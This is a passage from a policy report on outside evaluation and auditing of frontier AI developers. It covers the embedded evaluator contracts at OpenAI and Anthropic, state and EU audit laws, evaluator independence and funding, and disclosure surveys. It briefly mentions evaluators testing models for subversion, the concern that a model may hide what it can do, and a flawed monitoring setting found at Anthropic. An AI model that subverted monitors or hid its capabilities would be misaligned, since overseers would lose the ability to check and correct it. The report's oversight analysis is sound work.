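OpenAI has not yet provided what Altman promised, according to its assessor Transluce, which writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio.

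thezvi raises a more basic objection, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This was the first task on Amodei's list. An evaluator could complete all four assessments without learning whether OpenAI had skipped a safety check that it had promised to do.

OpenAI presents the contracts as a first phase. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it will help develop best practices. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, argued that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models, which were chosen for their importance to safety claims. Her argument has some merit, since an evaluator with a specific question may learn more from the right training records than from a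 year of Slack messages. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, also considers the projects reasonable if better ones follow.

Altman's pledge had no deadline, so the defence that the pilots are only a first phase can't be refuted yet, but the next contracts will test it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions, though they have not finalised the details. If the new terms include unrestricted contact with staff and a check on OpenAI's safety practices, the pilots will look like a step towards the pledge. If the terms again cover a few models for a few weeks, OpenAI will in effect have replaced the pledge with the weaker accord.

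California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The lawsuit could make OpenAI more cautious, because a court might now demand evaluators' notes.

### Six people in a large company

Anthropic has come closer to its pledge, but six people may be too few for the job. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He says that employee-level access means as many documents as an employee receives, and that a team that must also design its own tests will spend most of its time keeping up. He would judge Anthropic by whether the team grows as the models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted on the same page, calls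 the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both could be right, since a team can have good access and still be too small to make full use of it.

METR's earlier work gives a rough idea of what six people can do. Its study of AI acceleration at Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. Six people working 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about six studies of that size. They might work faster once they know the company, but they also have incidents to follow and safety commitments to check. Six studies a year could cover the largest risks if the team chooses well, but would leave much of the company unexamined.

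Apollo is sending OpenAI a team of the same size to answer four related questions in four months. OpenAI may therefore get a more thorough answer about subversion, while Anthropic's evaluators are free to look for more important problems in other areas.

### What has appeared, and what holds Anthropic to its word

By early December 2026, no assessment from either set of embedded contracts appeared to be public. METR has said its report on Anthropic will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

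Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that METR's November study of AI acceleration was separate from the embedded arrangement and had begun well before it, ETV Bharat reports. METR had what it called "unprecedented access to internal data", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Even so, Anthropic's redactions forced METR to leave out much of the evidence when it published its estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI. The narrower redaction categories in the embedded contract may improve on this, depending on how the contract defines them. Categories that covered training and computing power could still hide why progress is speeding up.

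Reputation is the main thing keeping Anthropic to the arrangement. The contract presumably binds it to the agreed terms while it lasts, but Anthropic has announced no minimum length, and no US law requires it to renew. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how reputation can influence AI companies. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

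This pressure works best on things that outsiders can see. Recruits and journalists would notice immediately if Anthropic expelled METR, but they would be slower to notice if engineers stopped answering questions or the company interpreted its redaction categories more broadly. METR's right to object publicly to redactions helps with the second problem. Outsiders' difficulty in seeing such details may also explain why Altman matched Amodei's promise within a day while OpenAI's contracts fell short of it. A job candidate can easily learn that both companies have embedded evaluators, but would have to read the contracts closely to see how much the terms differ.

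In his follow-up essay, published in November, Amodei acknowledges the need for something firmer and proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He describes Anthropic's actions so far as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

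## Audits required by law

Anthropic could end METR's stay by not renewing the contract, and OpenAI could offer its next assessors less than it offered its first. A law can remove that choice, and since 2024 legislators have tried several times to make outside scrutiny of frontier developers compulsory. Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits, which start in 2028.

Unlike an evaluation, an audit ends with a formal conclusion about whether the company met a written standard. Legislators can require a company to undergo an audit, whether or not it would have chosen to that year.

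Developers' own policies do not require outside tests. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's policy, which provides for such tests "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which does so "when available and feasible". Either company could skip an outside test and still claim to have followed its policy.

### A certificate for good management

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work with AI. The organisation needs, among other things, a policy, people responsible for it, a procedure for assessing risks and records showing that staff follow the procedure. An outside certification body examines these and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one.

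This is an audit, because the standard is written down and the certificate is a formal conclusion. But the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Heron's developer could decide that giving some help to virus-makers is acceptable and still keep its certificate, as long as it had an orderly procedure for assessing biological risk and followed it exactly. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such standards mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and were largely written before frontier models appeared.

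The certificate still has some value, because a company with no procedure for assessing risks would not get one, and good records make a deeper audit easier. But the public learns very little about Heron from the certificate.

If the certificate counts as an audit, Anthropic passed one months before METR's much more thorough review of the company's first sabotage risk report. This order complicates the history of adoption. Readers learn little about a review's depth from the word "audit" unless they know what the standard requires.

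### What the laws cover

The table compares the main texts. "Operations" are the calculations used to train a model, a rough measure of its scale.

| Text | Who is covered | What outsiders must check | Who picks them | What becomes public | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Compliance with the bill's safety duties, yearly from 2026 | Developer | Redacted audit report | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeats, if the breach caused harm or an imminent threat |
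| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | What the model can do and tends to do, and how well its safeguards work | Developer | Where necessary, the developer's summary of its risk assessment | None under the Code itself; AI Act fines of up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in revenue | Nothing | – | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
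| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from 2027) | As in California, with training costs above $100 million | Nothing | – | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | As in California | Compliance with the law's main safety duties and the company's own framework, yearly from 2028 | Developer, within independence rules | Summary and redacted audit report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
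| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Auditors | Nothing | Whoever orders the audit | Register of auditors | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

### The veto and the European detour

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when METR had just resumed publishing evaluations after a long gap. The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

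OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and, after the legislature made some of them, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The public debate was mostly about legal liability and whether a state should regulate frontier AI at all, and the audit clause attracted much less attention.

The EU chose a voluntary code backed by a binding law. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The experts who led the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for the riskiest models, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

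Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". An evaluator must not depend on the company for money, operations or management, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The company may not store or analyse the evaluator's test questions and answers without permission. The required evaluation is a test of the model rather than an audit, because the evaluator does not have to conclude whether the company complied with the Code.

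One of the Code's two exceptions lets a company skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the company must have no other reason to think the risk has grown. The reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code appeared can also qualify if the company knows it well and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

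A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a company releasing Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once. Once the company has shown that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it has little left to do for the other two if it applies similar safeguards. That seems sensible for smaller models in the same family. A clearly more capable successor should not qualify for these reduced requirements, but the company itself first judges whether a model qualifies.

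The other exception applies if the company looks for a qualified evaluator and can't appoint one. It must start the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Only a few dozen organisations do this work, so a company offering poor terms might not find one willing to accept.

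The Code's wording on external testing changed during drafting. The first draft called for enough independent testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, objected that a draft giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access on request went far beyond the usual practice of admitting selected assessors under strict conditions. The final Code requires "adequate" access and does not name the AI Office as a tester in this duty. The paper may not have influenced either change.

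The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now ask a company that has signed the Code why it did not use an outside evaluator.

### Laws that rely on disclosure

A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers and lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties (California governor's office, 2025). New York's RAISE Act follows much the same model.

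SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though it can lawfully report that none were. Neither state requires an audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Disclosure still helps outsiders hold a company to its commitments. They can check its conduct against its published framework, and a false statement about the framework can lead to a fine. But the public has no regular way to learn that a statement is false unless an employee speaks up or something goes wrong.

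### What Illinois will require

Illinois' governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely following the California and New York laws, with the audit requirement as a notable addition. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

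Illinois's audit clause largely repeats SB 1047's. Both texts require developers to "annually retain" an outside auditor to check compliance, examine internal controls and sign the result. Illinois therefore revived an idea from 2024 rather than building on the embedded assessments that began in 2026.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has published a framework covering ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its cybersecurity and the risks of using models internally. The auditor also checks whether the company publishes the required reports on new models, regularly sends the state its assessments of risks from internal use, and follows its framework, though a company that promises little in its framework would still pass easily.

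The company must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. METR had to negotiate for such documents. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The law does not expressly give the auditor the right to interview staff or run tests on a model, though an auditor could argue that model access counts as "materials" needed for some tests.

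Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no auditing standards as mature as those for financial audits, so the first auditors will have to decide for themselves how many records to sample and how serious a lapse must be before a company no longer "substantially" complies.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The same redactions can apply to the copy state officials see on request, so the law does not clearly entitle them to the full report. The law also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

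An unfavourable report does not stop the company from releasing models, but it could lead to a fine, because breaking one's own framework is a violation and the report would give the attorney general evidence. The fines are small, however. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered, and Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least that much. For a company of this size, the embarrassment of having no report to publish will probably matter more than the fine.

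The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, legislators negotiated amendments with Anthropic, though it is unclear whether these affected the audit clause. OpenAI had opposed the earlier SB 1047, but SB 315 leaves out some of that bill's most disputed parts, including its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Both companies already published frameworks and worked with outside evaluators, so a compliance audit would cost them less than it would cost a competitor that did neither.

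### California licenses the auditors

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or running an AI system in the state, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* nevertheless suggests that AI companies must now undergo audits.

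California's AB 1405 regulates AI auditors, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI company needs in order to comply with state law. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the audit's subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must describe the audit's limitations and state whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

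SB 813 adds a higher, voluntary tier. The state will designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organisations", and it can suspend or remove them for conflicts of interest, poor records or misleading reports. Developers have an incentive to hire an auditor who works to the standards identified under the law, because a court considering harm done by a model may take the audit into account, though the audit would not settle the case.

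An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for complying with the law and advanced standards reflecting best practice, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the final law, an existing agency instead draws on other bodies' standards to decide which auditors qualify. Mondaq expects companies to be able to reuse some earlier audits, including those under ISO/IEC 42001, after checking what they leave out. If the agency accepted these audits too readily, it would make a certificate of good management look like a safety check.

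The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed AB 1405 as drafted. According to Citizen Portal, it argued that the bill was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, so a register would create distrust. The lack of standards is a real problem, but a register would at least record who is doing audits and under what procedures, which would help the state develop standards later.

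Another California law signed that month, SB 1119, does require operators of companion chatbots to have independent audits, but on child safety, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. The legislature therefore did not object to compulsory audits in principle.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law requires an audit of a frontier developer. Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

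The bills differ in how much they would require. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. The power to block a release would create a direct consequence for an unsafe model, which Illinois lacks. Requiring approval is closer to licensing than to auditing, and the government would do the checking instead of a firm chosen by the developer.

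Developers have also backed a lighter approach in Washington. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes the September meeting that produced the White House accord as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. A few months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had supported a compulsory audit in Illinois. A company can consistently support both, but a voluntary promise to use an auditor or evaluator leaves it much more freedom than SB 315 does.

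The federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Illinois lets a company comply with federal rules instead of the state's only if the federal rules include audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override the Illinois law directly.

### Box-ticking and changes of mind

Brundage and colleagues, who want many more audits, warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. SB 315 creates one incentive for this because a company that breaks its framework can be fined, which gives its lawyers reason to promise less. Anthropic's promise on outside reviews of its risk reports, for example, is so loose that an auditor would struggle to show the company had broken it.

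A fixed checklist can also distract auditors from faults that nobody anticipated. An auditor asked only to confirm that Anthropic had a monitoring system might have missed the flawed setting that METR's researcher found there in March 2026. The law could leave the public knowing less if companies replaced open-ended assessments with compliance audits.

The argument for requiring audits by law is that voluntary arrangements lapse easily. METR published no evaluations for more than a year after March 2023, and companies could leave its *Frontier Risk Report* without announcement. Under SB 315, a large developer that stopped its audits would be breaking the law, and its missing report would be easy to notice. The law also covers companies that would never have volunteered for audits.

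Governments also drop or delay requirements, however. In California, Newsom vetoed one audit duty, and lawmakers removed the standards commission from SB 813. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the AI Act, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Illinois' audits do not begin until 2028, which gives companies time to ask for a delay.

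On balance, the lapses are a stronger argument for legislation than the danger of box-ticking is against it. That danger depends mostly on what the law requires auditors to check, which legislators can change. SB 315 already provides some protection. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it has weakened a promise. Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to set standards for auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

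California is considering whether to require audits by evaluators embedded in frontier AI companies. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered officials to consult experts on whether these companies should have to host a designated verification organisation on site for regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). The experts were also to consider requiring outside verification of companies' frameworks and risk assessments. Their recommendations were due by 16 November, and any such requirement would need a change in state law.

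## Who pays, chooses and protects the evaluators

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but each developer will choose its own auditor. A reader can trust an auditor or evaluator more if the developer can't reward it for a favorable report or punish it for a critical one. This independence depends on who pays the evaluator, who selects it, what future work it hopes for and how well the law protects it.

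### How a finding bends

Suppose an evaluator finds that the model Heron gives useful help with a dangerous virus in 3 of 100 attempts. She could honestly call this "rare" or "worrying". If Heron's developer provides half of her organisation's income, her managers have a reason to prefer "rare".

A developer that picks its own evaluators can distort the public record even if no evaluator softens its findings. Evaluators judge borderline results differently, and the developer can keep choosing those who tend to describe problems as "rare".

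The hope of future work affects even evaluators who take no money from the developer. The developer may refuse to let them test its next model, or they may want a job there one day. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that evaluators who once worked for an AI company may still own shares in it. Legal protection matters most when an evaluator wants to publish something unwelcome. A small nonprofit that fears being sued for breaching confidentiality may leave out a finding that it has the right to publish.

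Arthur Andersen faced several of these pressures at once as the auditor of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and losses. Andersen approved Enron's accounts while also earning millions from it in consulting fees and, in Koivula and Tlaie's account, ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. Enron chose and paid Andersen and could end both the audit and the consulting, so a harsh audit could have cost Andersen much more than the audit fee. Andersen had a legal duty to report honestly and risked its business by failing to, but that risk did not outweigh the fees. The scandal ended its auditing business in 2002.

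Nobody can be sure what Andersen's partners were thinking, but Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

### Which of Andersen's conditions hold in AI

The closest parallel is Faculty, the Accenture business that has embedded evaluators at Anthropic. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for this work directly, and NPR reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. A damning report from Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Neither company addressed this potential conflict in its press releases, but Anthropic acknowledged that the field has no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said it was paying because the work was urgent.

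METR takes no money from AI companies and now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an older fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR would accept donations from individual employees, though not from senior decision-makers. METR still gets free use of models, and it admits that needing the companies' cooperation gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

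Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with the company. METR's staff also includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR's reviews show little sign of favouritism, since it has repeatedly rejected Anthropic's reasoning about risk. But people who share a professional background may share blind spots, which a ban on donations does not prevent.

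Developers still choose nearly all of their private evaluators. They can also do without one, because US law does not yet require frontier developers to have an evaluator, whereas it required Enron to have an auditor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator with other sources of income can at least afford to give up a developer's business.

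### More money, few people

METR's funding has grown quickly. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC. In October of that year, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) suggested that each main area of its work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

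Donors may pay their commitments to METR over several years, so its yearly income has not necessarily grown fivefold. Some of its money comes from governments that test or supervise the same developers, since UK AISI is a donor and METR earns a little from a contract with the EU's AI Office.

AVERI, an institute that works on audit standards, launched in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff for two years. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers. These donations matter less for AVERI because it does not conduct audits. Brundage, its founder, says these donors want more accountability.

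Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from 8 employees to about 30 in 2026, according to CNBC.

| Organisation | Recent funding | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | $71 million in commitments, six months to August 2026 | Evaluations, reviews and embedded assessments |
| AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026 | Policy and standards for audits |
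| Vals AI | $40 million funding round, August 2026 | Tests of industry-specific tasks |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million from one donor, October 2026 | Research on AI progress, including benchmarks |
| Goodfire | $150 million funding round, February 2026 | Tools for examining models' internals |

The figure for Epoch AI, a nonprofit, comes from its *Support us* page. Of the five organisations, only METR and Goodfire have agreed to place people inside a frontier developer, so the total is weak evidence of how many developers could host evaluators at once.

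The money also buys fewer people than it might seem. AVERI's goal works out at about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, METR's $71 million would pay for roughly 150 person-years, or about three years of its current staff of just under 50. METR may need to pay more, because it competes with the developers for researchers. Barnes said that hiring was the main constraint on METR's work and that the developers' soaring pay made recruiting harder.

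### Goodfire, a supplier as assessor

In summer 2026, while OpenAI was investigating its security incidents, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, citing the same report, states that a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial deal. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, according to its *Our Series B*. The two companies did not reach an agreement. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

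In November, OpenAI made Goodfire an embedded assessor, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator, could become a major customer, and might make another offer to buy it. Few evaluators have so much to gain from pleasing the company they assess. A sale is realistic, since OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, whose platform helps businesses find weaknesses in their AI systems. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, also owns a small stake in Goodfire that it bought for $1 million in 2025.

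Goodfire's refusal to sell is some evidence of independence. A company that hopes to serve every developer would lose business if it seemed to belong to OpenAI, but also if it became known for embarrassing its customers.

Goodfire may well find problems that other monitoring misses, and OpenAI has good reason to want its help. But Goodfire, like Microsoft when it red-teamed GPT-5, is closer to a business partner than to an independent assessor. Its reassurance should therefore count for less than that of an evaluator with nothing to sell.

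### Researchers with no contract

Many people who probe AI models, such as academics, journalists and hobbyists, have ordinary accounts and no agreement with the developer. Developers' terms of service generally forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers have to try. The developer can't easily tell them from criminals, so it may suspend their accounts partway through their work. OpenAI turned off its ban system for UK AISI in 2025, but an unknown graduate student wouldn't get that exemption.

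In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that developers adopt a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish people for safety research done in good faith. Developers would agree not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers followed certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers, so that developers would not decide who may criticise them.

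At that time, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours of some kind, mostly in their rules for reporting security flaws. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the final say on whether someone had acted in good faith. A company is most likely to doubt the good faith of researchers who embarrass it, and they are the ones who most need protection. Without a good-faith check, however, a criminal could claim to be a researcher. Vetting by a university would help with both problems, though it would leave out hobbyists and journalists.

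Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues now feared having their personal phones searched for messages to outsiders. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

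### Remedies and their weak points

Under *pooled funding*, developers would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the largest. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to reduce antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money. Anthropic also thinks that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But assessors paid from a pool would still depend on the industry as a whole. A finding that nobody can reliably monitor AI agents would displease every contributor, and without a law requiring them to contribute, they could all stop paying.

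The fund, or some other outside body, could also assign evaluators to developers, so that developers couldn't seek out lenient ones. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police their own industry under government supervision. The main difficulty with assignment is trust. Anthropic gave METR deep access after years of working together, and would probably try to show much less to assigned evaluators it didn't know.

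*Accreditation* means that a public body licenses evaluators and can withdraw the licence. Fathom, a policy nonprofit that also funds AVERI, proposed licensed verification organisations in 2025 and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which includes them. OpenAI supports this part of the bill. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that rely on developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff". However, Andersen was a licensed auditor, and although licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, it does little to reduce the influence of fees and repeat business if the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator.

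A *cooling-off period* makes an evaluator wait before taking a job at a company she has assessed. OpenAI includes such periods in its rules for embedded assessors. Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a fixed time, so that none becomes dependent on a single company. Both rules worsen the shortage of evaluators. A researcher may avoid evaluation work if it closes off the best-paid jobs in the field, and rotation requires a second team as good as the first.

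Evaluators would be most independent if they were paid from a pooled fund and assigned to developers, because developers would then control neither payment nor selection. This would probably require a law, since a developer could otherwise refuse access to an assigned evaluator it dislikes.

### How far a shortage explains the limits

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post about METR's plans, said the amount of auditing METR would do depended partly on hiring and on developers' willingness to give access. Both factors still matter, but they limit different things.

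The number of evaluators limits how many developers can host a good team at once. Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House accord wanted a team that size, they would need 36 people. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, including those in operations and policy. Other organisations could supply some of the 36, but few have experience inside a frontier developer.

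Even when evaluators are available and ready to do more, the developer's schedule or terms can leave them with little time or access. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit five days, and the evaluators' own AEF-1 standard says that at least 20 are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that developers often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR also proposed a broader study of misalignment than OpenAI accepted.

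For developers that already work with evaluators, the depth of an evaluation is therefore limited more by the developer's willingness than by the shortage of evaluators. The shortage will matter more if many companies ask for embedded teams at once, or when the Illinois audits begin. More money may not solve it by then, because the developers already employ many of the qualified people and can outbid nonprofits for them. Brundage told Kahn that audit teams could combine accountants, security testers, academics and staff of safety nonprofits. That would help check whether a company followed its own rules, but accountants can't replace researchers who know how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

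## Which developers adopt late or not at all

OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the outside scrutiny described so far. Their competitors have started later or published less. It is often hard to tell which, because a company that never mentions outside tests may still have arranged some.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard on which outside experts grade developers, includes a survey of the companies. The first question is whether the company commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model for dangerous abilities or tendencies before release. Independent organisations are those with no financial or governance ties to the company.

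A company that answers yes then reports the highest level of technical access and the longest time any evaluator had. Access levels range from an ordinary filtered API to direct access to activations or weights. Other questions cover publication rights, limits on the number of queries, and whether the company keeps records of the evaluators' work.

*Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that the July 2025 edition covered seven companies, three of which answered the survey. Five of eight answered in December, which *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called a win for transparency. In 2026, five of nine answered, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026).

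In the table, "filters off" means a version without filters that may still refuse, unlike a helpful-only one.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes; helpful-only; 2–3 weeks | Yes; helpful-only; 2–3 weeks | Yes; helpful-only; 2–3 weeks |
| Anthropic | No reply | Yes; level and time not given | Yes; level and time not given |
| Google DeepMind | No reply | Yes; filters off; 3–5 weeks | Yes; filters off; 2–3 weeks |
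| Meta | No reply | No reply | Yes; helpful-only; time not given |
| xAI | No | Yes; helpful-only; over 5 weeks | No reply |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Yes; filters off; 3–5 weeks | Yes; helpful-only; time not given | No |

No company reported letting an evaluator fine-tune its model or see its activations or weights. Only xAI reported a testing period clearly longer than the EU Code's norm of 20 business days. It reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name its testers, and the institute cannot verify what companies tell it.

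Google DeepMind's longest test was shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because 3.1 Pro is an update and needs less testing, rather than because the company is cutting back. The company told the institute that it considers 3.0 Pro its most recent new flagship.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave answers about outside testing that are harder to reconcile. The Future of Life Institute recorded that in July 2025 Z.ai answered yes, but said only that it intended to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. In December it named the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), part of a government ministry, as having evaluated "general safety issues". In 2026 it answered no. The institute applied that answer to Z.ai's new model, GLM-5, but the questionnaire still listed GLM-4.6, the model in the December answer. Z.ai may therefore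 have stopped outside testing or contradicted itself.

### Developers and arrangements

The next table adds other arrangements and two companies the index does not cover, Microsoft and Amazon. "Not disclosed" means the company appears to have published nothing either way. "Not done" means the company said it had commissioned no such test.

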